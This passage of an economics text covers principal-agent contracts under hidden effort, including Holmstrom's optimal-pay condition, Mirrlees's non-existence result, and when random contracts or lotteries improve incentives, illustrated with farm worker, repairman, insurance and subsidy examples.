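If the agent's risk aversion also tends to zero, the limit depends on how quickly each party's risk aversion falls. If the principal's is always a third of the agent's, the agent takes a quarter of each extra unit, however small both become. Pay is fixed at every step if only the principal is exactly risk-neutral throughout, and the agent bears all the risk if only the agent is. Other ratios give other splits, which also shows why the theory does not determine the split when both parties are risk-neutral.

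Haubrich (1993), in *Sharing with a Risk-Neutral Agent*, studied a similar limit in a model where the principal is risk-neutral and cannot see the agent's effort. The usual solution for a risk-neutral agent is to let the agent bear all the risk, but a smaller stake may be enough if the agent has only a few possible levels of effort. For example, if working hard costs the agent the equivalent of 10 and adds 40 to the average outcome, a quarter of the outcome is enough. With two possible outcomes, Haubrich found that as the agent's risk aversion tends to zero, the optimal contract usually approaches the one with the smallest sufficient stake. Exceptions occur when the principal is indifferent between two levels of effort. In one, a risk-neutral agent bears all the risk, but if the agent is at all risk-averse, the principal prefers to pay a flat fee and accept less effort.

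## How hidden effort changes the rule

When effort is hidden, a fixed wage gives the worker no financial reason to work hard, so pay has to depend on the harvest, even if the owner is risk-neutral and better placed to bear the risk.

Suppose the probability of a good harvest is 75% if the worker works hard and 25% if not. As before, the worker has square-root utility, hard work lowers utility by 1 and the alternative is worth 7, so a fixed wage of 64 would be enough if the owner could see the effort. If the owner can't, the contract must also make the worker prefer hard work to laziness. Hard work raises the chance of a good harvest by 50 percentage points, so pay must provide at least 2 more units of utility in a good year than in a bad one. The cheapest such contract pays 72.25 in a good year and 42.25 in a bad one, for utilities of 8.5 and 6.5. It costs the owner 64.75 on average, 0.75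 more than when effort is visible.

The ratio of marginal utilities, G′(x − w)/U′(w), is now 17 in a good year and 13 in a bad one. Under the fixed wage it was 16 in both.

### The condition for optimal pay

Let f(x, a) be the probability density of outcome x when the agent's effort is a, and let f_a be the rate at which that density changes as effort increases. The agent chooses the effort that maximises E[U(w(x))] − V(a). At that effort, a little more work adds as much expected utility through pay as it costs:

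∫ U(w(x)) f_a(x, a) dx = V′(a).

The principal's problem now has two constraints, participation with multiplier λ and this one with multiplier μ. For a given outcome x, the terms of the Lagrangian that contain the payment are

G(x − w)f + λU(w)f + μU(w)f_a.

Setting the derivative with respect to w equal to zero and dividing by U′(w)f gives Holmstrom's condition:

G′(x − w) / U′(w) = λ + μ·f_a(x, a)/f(x, a).

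Stole calls the rule under hidden effort a modified Borch rule. The probabilities no longer cancel, so the contract's shape depends on how effort affects the chance of each outcome.

The new term, f_a/f, is the proportional change in an outcome's likelihood per unit of extra effort. It is positive for outcomes that more effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. With only two effort levels, the equivalent is 1 − f_L/f_H, where f_L and f_H are the outcome's probabilities under low and high effort. In the farm example, this equals 2/3 for a good harvest and −2 for a bad one. With λ = 16 and μ = 1.5, the condition gives the ratios of 17 for the good harvest and 13 for the bad one.

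Statisticians use the same ratio, f_a/f, to judge which of two distributions produced an observation. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, point out that the principal has nothing to infer, because the agent's choice can be predicted from the contract. The best contract still rewards outcomes that would count as evidence of hard work and penalises those that would count against it. Holmstrom also explains that changing pay in one outcome affects incentives in proportion to f_a and disturbs risk sharing in proportion to f, so pay should depart furthest from the Borch rule where f_a is large relative to f.

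### Why the ratio must vary

Probabilities add up to 1 at every level of effort, so f_a sums to zero across outcomes, and f_a/f averages zero. If f_a/f were the same in every outcome, it would be zero everywhere, and effort would not affect the probabilities. So if effort does affect them and μ is positive, the ratio of marginal utilities must vary with the outcome.

Holmstrom proved that μ is positive when the agent is risk-averse and more effort makes high outcomes more likely. Suppose μ were zero or negative. Pay would then be no higher than under the Borch rule in outcomes that signal more effort, and no lower in the others. Under the Borch rule the principal's share already rises with the outcome, so the principal would gain from a little more effort. But the condition for the best level of effort sets this gain equal to μ times a number that cannot be negative, so μ must be positive.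 The principal would therefore prefer more effort than the second-best contract induces.

Pay can fall as the outcome improves, even when μ is positive. In an example from Stole, low, middling and high outcomes have probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50% under high effort, and 50%, 40% and 10% under low effort, so a middling outcome is the strongest sign of low effort. If the farm worker faced these probabilities, the best contract would pay about 61 for a low harvest, 31 for a middling one and 75 for a high one. The worker would then want to spoil part of a middling crop to collect the higher pay for a low one. If the owner cannot prevent this, the contract must never pay less for a larger harvest.

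Pay rises with the outcome if f_a/f does, which economists call the *monotone likelihood ratio property*.

### The repairman with hidden effort

In the earlier example of the repairman, the owner is risk-neutral, the repairman's utility is 2√w − a², and the machine's running time x has an exponential distribution with mean a. For this distribution f_a/f = (x − a)/a², so a longer run is always a better sign. Marginal utility is 1/√w, and the condition becomes

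√w = λ + μ(x − a)/a².

Suppose the owner wants effort a but the repairman chooses b. The average running time is then b, and the expected utility of pay is 2[λ + μ(b − a)/a²]. This rises with b at a rate of 2μ/a², while the cost of effort rises at a rate of 2b. These rates are equal at b = a if μ = a³. Because the benefit is linear in b and the cost is convex, the repairman can't do better by choosing any other effort.

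The owner still has to choose a. Under this contract, the owner gains 1 − 2λa − 2a³ per unit of extra effort. The condition for the best effort sets this equal to 2μ, or 2a³, so

4a³ + 2λa = 1.

With λ = ½, the solution is a = ½, which gives μ = ⅛ and pay of (¼ + x/2)².

| Running time, x | f_a/f | Ratio of marginal utilities | Repairman's pay | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
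| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.75 | 3.06 | −0.06 |

Penalties for short runs are small because short runs are common, and large penalties would expose the repairman to too much risk. Long runs are rare, so the bonuses for them can be large. Once the machine has run for 1.5 units of time, each further unit adds more than 1 to the repairman's pay, so the owner's share falls as the run gets longer. Under the Borch rule, optimal risk sharing never makes the owner's share fall as output rises.

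Holmstrom compares the first best and the second best by the weighted sum of utilities, with λ = ½ in both. In the first best, pay is a fixed ¼, effort is 1 and the sum is ¾. In the second best, effort is ½ and the sum is 9/16.

The same weight divides the gains very differently when effort is visible and when it is hidden. The repairman's utility net of effort is 0 with visible effort but ¾ with hidden effort, because he works less and receives slightly more on average. The owner's average income falls from ¾ to 3/16. If the repairman's utility had to be ¾ in both cases, the owner would keep about 0.32 with visible effort and 0.19 with hidden effort.

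### What else pay should depend on

Under the Borch rule, with shared beliefs and no other income, pay depends only on the total to be divided. With hidden effort, it should also depend on any other verifiable signal that changes f_a/f. Holmstrom proved that such a signal, however noisy, makes both parties better off if collecting it costs nothing, but a signal that adds no information about effort has no value.

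Suppose the machine can also fail because of a part that the repairman does not maintain. If the owner can tell which part failed, f_a/f is x/a² when that part fails and (x − a)/a² when a part he maintains fails. For the same running time, the repairman should therefore receive more if the part that failed was not one he maintains.

The condition also gives a reason for insurance deductibles that does not depend on payment limits. If careful driving reduces the chance of an accident but does not affect the damage, f_a/f has the same value after every accident, and that value is lower than without an accident. A risk-neutral insurer should then leave the driver with a fixed amount of money if there is no accident and a smaller fixed amount if there is one, whatever the damage. A policy that pays for everything above a fixed deductible does this.

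### When harsher penalties are always better

*The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, first circulated in 1975) showed that contracts can come arbitrarily close to the first best even though effort is hidden. In the standard example, the agent has logarithmic utility and the outcome has a normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation σ. No contract reaches the first best, so there is no optimal contract.

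Suppose σ is 10, effort costs the agent a²/20,000, the principal is risk-neutral and wants an effort of 100, and the agent could earn a sure 30 elsewhere. With visible effort, a fixed wage of 49.46 would be enough. With hidden effort, the principal can pay a slightly higher wage unless the outcome falls below some cutoff, in which case pay drops almost to zero. Each contract in the table makes 100 the agent's best choice of effort and is just good enough for the agent to accept:

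| Cutoff | Chance of the penalty | Utility lost if it applies | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 in 741 | 23 | 50.92 |
| 60 | 1 in 32,000 | 747 | 50.64 |
| 50 | 1 in 3.5 million | 67,000 | 50.42 |
| 0 | 1 in 10²³ | 10²¹ | 49.95 |

As the cutoff falls further, average pay approaches 49.46 but cannot reach it. Only a fixed wage costs that little, and the agent would do no work under a fixed wage.

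The principal's cost falls because very bad outcomes are strong evidence about effort. A penalty of D units of utility in a given outcome lowers the agent's expected utility in proportion to Df and strengthens incentives in proportion to D|f_a|. For a normal distribution, f_a/f = (x − a)/σ², which falls without limit as the outcome gets worse. Penalizing worse outcomes therefore provides the same incentive with a smaller loss of expected utility, so the principal has less to compensate.

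The same failure appears in Holmström's condition. The ratio of marginal utilities on the left is always positive, but the right side becomes negative when the outcome is bad enough. With a risk-neutral principal and logarithmic utility, the left side equals pay, w, so pay should be linear in the outcome. In this example the line is about 49.71 + 0.49(x − 100). For outcomes below about −1, it would require negative pay, for which logarithmic utility is undefined.

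### Unbounded utility and infinite marginal utility

The harsh penalties in this example depend on the agent's utility being unbounded below, although Hart and Holmstrom describe the agent as having unbounded marginal utility. The two properties are easy to confuse because logarithmic utility has both. Square-root utility has unbounded marginal utility but never falls below zero. An agent with square-root utility and a wage of 64 therefore cannot lose more than 8 units of utility, so the principal cannot keep making the penalty harsher as it becomes rarer.

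An agent with square-root utility may still be paid nothing in very bad outcomes. When λ + μ·f_a/f is negative for an outcome, any pay there would weaken incentives by more than the income is worth to the agent, so the best payment is zero. Under the Borch rule, infinite marginal utility at zero would rule out a zero payment. With hidden effort it does not, so the Inada condition at zero neither causes Mirrlees's problem nor guarantees a positive payment.

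An optimum can fail to exist even if f_a/f is bounded below. Moroni and Swinkels (2014), in *Existence and non-existence in the moral hazard problem*, showed that this happens for some costs of effort whenever utility falls to minus infinity at a finite amount of money, as ln w does at zero.

The repairman is an example if his utility is ln w − a². The most demanding contract that satisfies Holmström's condition pays him in proportion to the running time. Extra effort then raises the expected utility of his pay at a rate of 1/a, but the effort itself lowers his utility at a rate of 2a, which is greater for any effort above about 0.71. To induce more effort than that, the owner must add penalties for the shortest runs, and can always save a little by making them harsher and rarer. But the owner's expected cost does not approach the first-best level, because even the shortest run is only weak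 evidence of low effort.

### Limits on payments

According to Moroni and Swinkels, an optimal contract always exists in their setting if utility has a finite lower bound, which a minimum payment provides. If the agent in the normal example must receive at least 10, the best contract follows the earlier straight line for outcomes above about 19 and pays 10 below that. It costs 49.71 on average, only 0.25 more than the first best. Even the harshest penalties could save no more than that 0.25, so it matters little in practice that no optimal contract exists here without a minimum payment.

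Holmstrom set a lower limit on pay, based on the agent's wealth, and an upper limit, based on the principal's wealth plus the outcome. With more general distributions, these limits are not enough to prove that an optimal contract exists, because pay might rise and fall more and more often across a sequence of ever better contracts, so that the sequence never converges to a single contract. He therefore also limited the total variation in pay as the outcome changed.

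Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2009), in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems*, objected that a contract outside this restricted class might be better. Their own proof needs neither the limit on variation nor an upper limit on pay. Besides some technical conditions, it requires that the agent's utility and the principal's losses be bounded below and that very high utility become disproportionately expensive to provide. When the reward is money, the cost condition holds if marginal utility tends to zero as pay grows, which is the Inada condition at infinity. The proof allows lotteries over pay, although the best contract may not use them.

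Hart and Holmstrom had a more practical objection to the near-optimal penalty contracts, which is that the principal would need to know the agent's preferences and the distribution of outcomes exactly. The contracts also work badly if the agent can watch the results during the week and adjust their effort. An agent who is safely above the cutoff by Wednesday has no reason to work on Thursday.

### A risk-neutral agent

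A risk-neutral agent can bear all the risk, so the principal does not have to choose between sharing risk well and motivating effort. Under the earlier fixed-rent contract, w(x) = x − c, the agent chooses the effort that maximises E[x] − V(a). This is the first-best effort, because the agent receives the whole gain from working harder. Stole describes this arrangement as selling the enterprise to the agent. The principal's income is constant, so the contract also satisfies the Borch rule, and μ is zero.

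Harris and Raviv's argument for this contract still works when effort is hidden. After the sale, the agent could work exactly as before and be just as well off, and may find a better level of effort. The contract therefore does at least as well as any other, including those that depend on directly observed effort, so monitoring a risk-neutral agent has no value in their model.

The agent must be able to pay c after a bad outcome. Suppose the repairman's utility is w − a² and his alternative is worth zero. The best effort is then ½, and the owner can sell him the machine's earnings for c = ¼. In 39% of cases the machine earns less than ¼ before it fails, so a repairman with no savings could not pay.

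If the owner is also risk-neutral and has other funds, a bonus can solve this problem. The owner pays about 1.85 if the machine runs for at least 1 unit of time and nothing otherwise. An effort of ½ is again a best choice for the repairman, the chance of a bonus is 13.5%, and the owner's average income is still ¼. But the repairman would do equally well with no effort, so a small error in the owner's estimates could make the contract fail. Hart and Holmstrom note that infinitely many contracts of this kind are first-best when the agent is risk-neutral, but that only the sale remains optimal if the agent receives some noisy information about the task before choosing an effort level.

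### When small changes in effort are the only ones that matter

The derivation of Holmström's condition used the *first-order approach*, which assumes that an agent who cannot gain from a small change in effort cannot gain from a large one either. This assumption can fail because an agent who does not want to work slightly less may still prefer not to work at all.

The standard conditions for the first-order approach to be valid, which Stole credits to Mirrlees and Rogerson, are restrictive. The likelihood ratio f_a/f must rise with the outcome, and the probability of falling short of any given outcome must decrease at a diminishing rate as effort rises. Hart and Holmstrom knew of no distribution that meets both conditions when the outcome is effort plus noise or effort times noise.

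Azevedo and Wolff (2025) showed in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* that the first-order approach is valid much more often if pay has a lower limit and the agent has a good enough alternative. In their main example, the agent has logarithmic utility and $50,000 of wealth, and output is normal with a standard deviation of $50,000. The approach fails when the agent would accept a job worth as little as −$1,000, but works at every positive reservation wage they plotted.

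An agent with a poor alternative will accept a contract that pays nothing unless output is high, but may then do best by making no effort and collecting the minimum. As the alternative improves, the principal has to pay at lower output too, which makes zero effort less attractive. Eventually the agent's expected utility becomes a concave function of effort, so the effort that satisfies the first-order condition is the best one.

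The theorem requires a "sufficiently high" reservation utility but doesn't specify how high, so Azevedo and Wolff tested 25 numerical cases. Except in cases with the Student t distribution, the approach worked for all reservation wages above a threshold. That threshold was at most slightly higher than what the agent would earn if the principal did not have to ensure participation. The Student t distribution has fat tails, so a disastrous outcome is more likely to result from bad luck than from low effort, and f_a/f does not rise steadily with output. The theorem covers the cheapest way to induce a given effort, but the numerical results were similar when the principal also chose the effort.

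### Commitments that reduce the agent's risk

When effort is hidden, a risk-averse agent usually bears more risk than under the Borch rule. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) finds the opposite when the hidden choice is the timing of an investment.

In one example, a government wants a firm to invest now. A subsidy of y will cost the government either y or 2y, with equal probability, and both sides will learn the actual cost next period. Investing costs the firm 6 and brings in 1 per period for up to two periods, plus the subsidy. The firm therefore needs an average subsidy of 4 to invest now. If the government can make the subsidy depend on when the firm invests, it should pay 8 if subsidies turn out to be cheap and nothing if they turn out to be expensive, at an average cost of 4.

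If the subsidy cannot depend on the firm's decision, the firm will wait and invest only if subsidies are cheap, which gives it an expected profit of 1.5. To prevent this, the government has to promise 5 in the cheap case and 3 in the expensive one. The average subsidy is still 4, but its average cost rises to 5.5. The firm gains nothing from the greater certainty because it is risk-neutral, so the government provides it only to remove the firm's reason to wait.

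In the general model, the firm may be risk-averse, and bad news can arrive at any of several dates. Choi and colleagues show that when the government can reward investment directly and every subsidy is positive, the best subsidies satisfy the Borch rule. When investment is hidden and the firm is tempted to wait, the subsidy is generally too low in the good state and too high in bad ones. It is highest when bad news arrives early, because the firm could most easily wait for that news. The model could apply to subsidies for wind farms or promises to buy a vaccine before it is developed.

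## When adding a lottery to the contract helps

A contract with a lottery can be better than any contract that is deterministic in the weak sense if the agent's utility is not separable in pay and effort, or if the lottery takes place before the agent works. Otherwise, by Holmstrom's result on signals, pay should not depend on a lottery, even if effort is hidden, because the lottery's outcome reveals nothing about how hard the agent worked.

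### Replacing a lottery with a sure payment

With separable utility, a principal can save money by replacing a lottery over pay with its certainty equivalent. Suppose the repairman, whose utility is 2√w − a², receives 1 or 9 with equal probability for some running time. The lottery costs the owner 5 on average, but a sure payment of 4 gives the repairman the same utility.

The replacement also preserves his incentives when effort is hidden. His pay gives him the same expected utility in every outcome as before, and his effort affects only the chance of each outcome and the disutility a². Each effort level therefore gives him the same overall expected utility as under the old contract, so he still accepts and chooses the same effort.

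### When risk aversion depends on effort

The argument requires a sure payment that is worth as much to the agent as the lottery at every level of effort. Such a payment may not exist if effort changes the agent's attitude to risk.

Suppose an agent has utility w − 1 when working hard and 2√w when idle, so the agent is risk-averse only when idle. The agent's outside option is worth 4, and the outcome carries no information about effort.

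| Pay | Average cost | Utility if working hard | Utility if idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.47 |
| 1 or 9, with equal probability | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed 5.83 | 5.83 | 4.83 | 4.83 |

A fixed payment has to be at least 5.83 to make hard work as attractive as idleness. The lottery achieves this at an average cost of 5, which is what the principal would have to pay if effort were visible. (A slightly wider lottery, such as one that pays 0.9 or 9.1, makes hard work strictly better at the same average cost.) The lottery is worth a sure 5 to a hard-working agent but only a sure 4 to an idle one. Replacing it with a sure 5 would therefore leave the reward for hard work unchanged and make idleness more attractive.

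Arnott and Stiglitz (1988), in *Randomization with Asymmetric Information*, studied lotteries over insurance policies when a customer's hidden effort reduces the chance of an accident. They found that an insurer never needs to include more than three policies in the lottery, because the probabilities have to satisfy only three linear equations: they must add up to 1, give the customer the required expected utility, and make the intended effort worthwhile.

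### A test for small lotteries

Gauthier and Laroque (2014), in *On the value of randomization*, give a general test. Let z be the list of payments in a contract. The principal maximises f(z) subject to constraints gₙ(z) ≥ 0, and the Lagrangian is

L = f(z) + Σ λₙgₙ(z).

The test uses the *Hessian* of L, the table of its second derivatives, at the best contract without a lottery. Gauthier and Laroque proved that, apart from degenerate cases, some small lottery improves the contract if and only if the Hessian has a positive eigenvalue, which means that L curves upward in some direction.

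L can curve upward at an optimum because the usual second-order condition rules this out only for changes that keep the binding constraints satisfied. In the example there is one payment, 5.83, and one binding constraint, so no such change exists. A higher payment wastes money, and a lower one makes the agent stop working. A lottery pays more than 5.83 half the time and less the other half. The constraint has to hold only on average, so the two first-order effects cancel and only the curvature matters.

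Here L = −w + μ(w − 1 − 2√w), where μ is the multiplier on the incentive constraint. Setting the derivative to zero at w = 5.83 gives μ = 1.71. The second derivative is then 0.061, which is positive, so a small lottery helps. To build one, Gauthier and Laroque add t to the payment or subtract t from it with equal probability, then shift both payments slightly so that the constraint holds again. With t = 1 the payments are 6.80 and 4.80, which saves 0.03 on average. The much larger lottery of 1 or 9 saves 0.83. The test covers only small lotteries, and Arnott and Stiglitz point out that a large one may help even where a small one does not.

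In the hidden-effort problem, each payment appears in its own term of the Lagrangian, so one can test each outcome separately. Suppose there are two effort levels, high and low, and the principal wants high effort. Write U_H and U_L for the agent's utility at each level, and f_H and f_L for the probabilities of the outcome. The condition for the best payment is

G′(x − w) = (λ + μ)U_H′(w) − μ(f_L/f_H)U_L′(w).

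Using this equation to eliminate λ + μ from the second derivative, one finds that a small lottery helps in that outcome exactly when

μ(f_L/f_H)U_L′(w)(A_L − A_H) > G′(x − w)(Aₚ + A_H).

A_H and A_L are the agent's absolute risk aversion under high and low effort, and Aₚ is the principal's. The left side measures how much the lottery discourages low effort, and the right side measures how much the extra risk hurts the two parties. A lottery is most useful in outcomes that are much more likely under low effort. Gjesdal (1982), in *Information and Incentives*, had described the same balance, in which random pay is efficient when risk encourages effort strongly enough relative to both parties' risk aversion.

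If utility is separable, A_L equals A_H, so the left side is zero and no small lottery helps. The same is true if utility has the form g(a) + k(a)u(w), which Grossman and Hart used in 1983. In this form, effort changes how much the agent enjoys money but not the agent's risk aversion. The earlier farm worker with utility h√w, who had less time to spend money in wet years, is an example. A lottery then has the same certainty equivalent at every level of effort, so the sure-payment argument rules out large lotteries too.

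More generally, a small lottery cannot help if the agent is at least as risk-averse under the effort the principal wants as under any other effort. Gauthier and Laroque credit this condition to Bennardo and Chiappori's *Bertrand and Walras Equilibria under Moral Hazard* (2003). If the principal wants the highest effort, a small lottery can therefore help only if working harder makes the agent less risk-averse.

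The condition rules out lotteries in many cases where effort costs money. With utility U(w − κ(a)), an agent who works harder has less money left. Under logarithmic or square-root utility, having less money makes a person more risk-averse, so the hard-working agent dislikes the lottery more than the lazy one does. Fagart and Fluet (2012) note in *The First-Order Approach when the Cost of Effort is Money* that, in this setting, risk aversion does not fall with effort exactly when it does not rise with wealth. Most economists assume the latter, so the cases where a lottery helps are in other settings, such as those where work affects an agent's tastes or opportunities.

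### Rewards that come in lumps and evaluations nobody can check

The sure-payment argument also requires that the principal can pay the certainty equivalent. Kadan and colleagues show that random contracts may be necessary when there are only finitely many possible rewards and signals. Suppose a firm's only reward is a promotion worth 10 units of utility to a worker. Working hard lowers the worker's utility by 2 units and raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. Guaranteeing a promotion after a success would raise the expected benefit of working hard by 5 units, more than twice what is needed. A 40% chance of promotion after a success would raise it by exactly 2 units, and the firm would promote far fewer people. The firm would not need the lottery if it could pay any amount of money.

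Lotteries can also help when the principal alone judges the agent's work. A principal who must pay more after a good evaluation has a reason to report a bad one. One remedy is for the principal to pay the same total either way, but give part of it to a third party after a bad evaluation. Lang (2023) shows that a random contract can do without the third party, because the principal and the agent have different attitudes to risk. Suppose a contract pays 5 for certain after a good evaluation, and 1 or 9 with equal probability after a bad one. Both cost a risk-neutral principal 5 on average, so the principal gains nothing by lying. An agent with utility 2√w gets utility of 4.47 from the certain payment and an expected utility of 4 from the lottery, and so has a reason to work for the good evaluation.

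### Drawing a whole contract before the agent works

In all these examples, the agent works first and learns the result of the lottery later. Economists call this *ex post randomisation*. Under *ex ante randomisation*, the principal draws one of several contracts at random and tells the agent which it is before the agent chooses how hard to work. *Ex ante Randomization in Agency Models* (Fellingham, Kwon and Newman, 1984) found that such a draw can be efficient even with separable utility, whether effort is visible or hidden.

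In the earlier farm example with hidden effort, the owner must pay 64.75 on average to induce hard work. A fixed wage of 49 gives the worker a utility of 7, the same as the worker's alternative, but induces no effort. Suppose a good harvest sells for 31.5 more than a bad one. Hard work makes a good harvest 50 percentage points more likely, so it adds 15.75 to average proceeds. This equals the extra average pay, so the owner is indifferent between the two contracts.

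Now suppose the owner tosses a coin before the season starts:

| Result of the toss | Pay, good harvest | Pay, bad harvest | Average pay | Worker's utility after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hard | 64 | 36 | 57 | 6.5 |
| Take it easy | 56.25 | 56.25 | 56.25 | 7.5 |

The worker's expected utility before the toss is still 7. Average pay is 56.625, and hard work adds 15.75 only half the time, or 7.875 on average. The owner's net cost is 48.75, compared with 49 for either contract without the toss.

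The saving arises because inducing hard work adds less to average pay when the worker is less well paid. It adds 14.75 when the contract has to provide a utility of 6.5, and 16.75 when it has to provide 7.5. The owner therefore induces hard work only when the toss selects the contract worth 6.5. A single contract of intermediate value would lose this advantage, because the worker's effort could no longer depend on the toss. The worker must also commit before the toss, since anyone who could still leave afterwards would turn down the contract worth 6.5.

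Arnott and Stiglitz describe the general condition with a graph of the highest expected utility a customer can get, without a lottery, at each level of the insurer's profit. If this curve bends upward at the chosen level of profit, a lottery between a more profitable and a less profitable contract helps, and two contracts are always enough. Without hidden effort, and with effort fixed, the curve bends downward because marginal utility falls. It can bend upward when effort responds more strongly to an increase in profit than to a decrease. In the farm example, the upward bend is a kink where the owner switches from one level of effort to the other.

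How often the condition holds depends on the form of the utility function. *Preference representation and randomization in principal-agent contracts* (Arya, Young and Fellingham, 1993) compares two kinds of agent with constant absolute risk aversion. If utility is the sum of a part for wealth and a part for effort, such as −e^(−γw) − V(a), optimal contracts often require an ex ante lottery. If the two parts are multiplied, as in −e^(−γ(w − κ(a))), optimal contracts never require one. In the second case effort costs the agent the same amount of money at every level of pay, so the principal cannot pay a worse-off agent less for it. Separable utility therefore often makes lotteries over contracts useful, even though it rules out lotteries over payments.

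### When the agent's type is hidden

A principal may know less than the agent about the agent's costs, risks or tastes. The principal then usually offers a menu of contracts designed so that each type of agent chooses the one intended for it. Adding a lottery to one contract may keep other types from choosing it.

Gauthier and Laroque (2021), in *Certainty Equivalence and Noisy Redistribution*, asked when sure amounts can replace the lotteries in such a menu without changing anyone's choice. In general, this works only if each lottery has the same certainty equivalent for every type. For example, Arnott and Stiglitz considered insurance customers with high and low accident risks, where the high-risk customers are tempted by the policy meant for the low-risk ones. If everyone has the same utility function, adding a lottery to that policy never helps, because both groups value its random payments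 in the same way. If the high-risk customers are much more risk-averse, the lottery deters them from choosing it, and the insurer can give the low-risk group more cover on average.

A lottery may help only if the difference in risk aversion is large. Gauthier and Laroque (2014) apply their test to a government that cannot tell disabled people, who are meant to receive an allowance, from workers who pretend to be disabled. Making the allowance random hurts disabled people, but it also discourages workers from pretending. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and an extra unit of money is worth half as much to a worker who works as to a worker living on the allowance. A random allowance can then help only if a worker living on it would be more than 1.5 times as risk-averse as a disabled person.

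Strausz (2004), in *Deterministic versus Stochastic Mechanisms in Principal–Agent Models*, disproved a simpler rule that textbooks gave for contracts in which utility is linear in money. The rule was that lotteries over the agent's task are useless if more efficient types are less averse to risk in the size of the task. The argument was that an efficient agent normally wants to pass for an inefficient one, and a lottery will not deter the efficient agent, who is less risk-averse.

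In his counterexample, agents A and B are equally likely. Doing an amount q of work costs A q², and costs B only q²/2 up to q = 2 and 2q − 2 beyond that. B is therefore more efficient, and indifferent to risk for amounts above 2. But the principal values A's work at 10q and B's at only q, and would like A to do 3 and B to do 1. No menu without a lottery can achieve this, because any extra pay that persuades A to do more work than B would also persuade B to do more. Without a lottery, the principal does best by giving both the same contract, which economists call *bunching*.

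| Menu | A's work | A's pay | B's work | B's pay | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best menu without a lottery | 2.75 | 7.56 | 2.75 | 7.56 | 7.56 |
| Even lottery for B | 2.75 | 7.56 | 2 or 3.33 | 7.44 | 7.58 |
| Rare, very large task for B | 3 | 9 | 1 (99%) or 22.2 (1%) | 5.92 | 8.15 |

In this case A is tempted to take B's contract, and A dislikes the risk of a large task more than B does. As the large task becomes rarer and larger, the principal's payoff approaches 8.25, which is what the principal would get without a lottery if A did 3, B did 1 and A could not take B's contract.

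The standard method for finding the best menu keeps only the constraints that stop each type from imitating the next less efficient one. Strausz also proved that if the resulting solution assigns more work to more efficient types, it satisfies the other constraints too, and no lottery can improve on it. This is because substituting for the payments turns the principal's objective into a sum with a separate term for each type. Each term is the average of some function of that type's task, and an average cannot exceed the function's highest value. The principal can therefore do no better than assign the task with the highest value for certain. The proof does not require anyone to be risk-averse. Most applications of the theory involve no bunching, so ignoring lotteries in them does no harm.

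When the agent has a hidden type, the principal can also gain by leaving the agent uncertain about how pay will depend on performance. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2014) study an agent with two tasks who alone knows which is easier. If the contract states how much weight each task gets, the agent can concentrate on the easier one. If the principal leaves the weights uncertain until the work is done, the agent divides effort more evenly but bears more risk.

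### A principal who fears the worst case

Lotteries over payments that discourage laziness or imitation all rely on differences in risk aversion. A lottery over contracts can help even when both parties are risk-neutral, if the principal does not know everything the agent could do. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) studies a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions, suspects there are others, and judges a contract by the lowest average income it could bring her. The agent's pay cannot be negative. Gabriel Carroll had shown in 2015 that the best single contract in this setting pays the agent a fixed share of output.

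Suppose the one known action produces 1 on average and costs the agent 0.25. If the contract pays the agent 50% of the output, the agent gains 0.25. But the agent may also have a costless action that produces only 0.5 and gives the same gain. If the agent takes it, the principal keeps 0.25, which is the most any single contract can guarantee.

Now suppose the principal tosses a coin to choose between shares of 50% and 40%, and tells the agent the result. The worst case for a 40% share on its own is a costless action that produces 0.375, which would leave the principal 0.225. But an agent with only this alternative would choose the known action under the 50% share, leaving the principal 0.5. Under either share, an agent with both costless actions prefers the one that produces 0.5, so no set of actions is the worst for both contracts. The worst case for the coin toss is an agent with the 0.5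 action, which leaves the principal 0.25 or 0.30, an average of 0.275. A fixed share of 45% guarantees only 0.244, so the gain does not come from paying a lower average share.

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found the best lottery. Each contract it can select pays a fixed share, and the share lies between zero and an upper limit s\*. The probability that it is no higher than s is

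ln(1 − s)/ln(1 − s\*).

With one known action that produces 1 at a cost of c, the lottery's guarantee is the maximum of (s − c)/(−ln(1 − s)) over the share s, reached at s\*. For c = 0.25, s\* is about 62% and the guarantee is 0.38, about 50% more than the 0.25 from the best single contract. As c approaches 1, the ratio of the lottery's guarantee to the single contract's grows without limit.

The agent may gain as well. In one of their examples, the agent can produce 4 at a cost of 1, or 1.25 at no cost. Without a lottery, the principal's best guarantee is 1.25, which comes from offering the agent a share close to zero and relying on the costless action. The best lottery raises the guarantee to 1.53 and almost always gives the agent a positive share.

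The lottery helps only if the agent learns its result before acting, because two risk-neutral parties would treat a later draw the same as its average. The ban on negative pay also matters, because without it the principal could sell the enterprise to the agent for a fixed price and guarantee the whole surplus from the known actions.

The lottery helps only if the principal assumes that the agent's possible actions do not depend on the result of the draw. This is the least secure assumption, though it is reasonable if the actions reflect the available technology, which a coin toss cannot change. A principal who instead evaluates each contract by its own worst case, even after the draw, gains nothing from the lottery. Kambhampati notes that decision theorists have defended both attitudes.

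### Why explicit lotteries are rare

Arnott and Stiglitz knew of no explicitly random contracts in competitive insurance markets, although their theory gave no reason to think the conditions for them were unusual. One explanation is that customers may not understand such contracts or think them unfair. Complicated contracts are also costly to write and enforce.

Customers might also insure themselves against the lottery. In the example with payments of 1 or 9, an idle agent who could swap the lottery for its average of 5 would have a utility of 4.47 and no reason to work. Each customer would gain from this insurance, but if everyone bought it, the original insurer could no longer use lotteries to encourage care.

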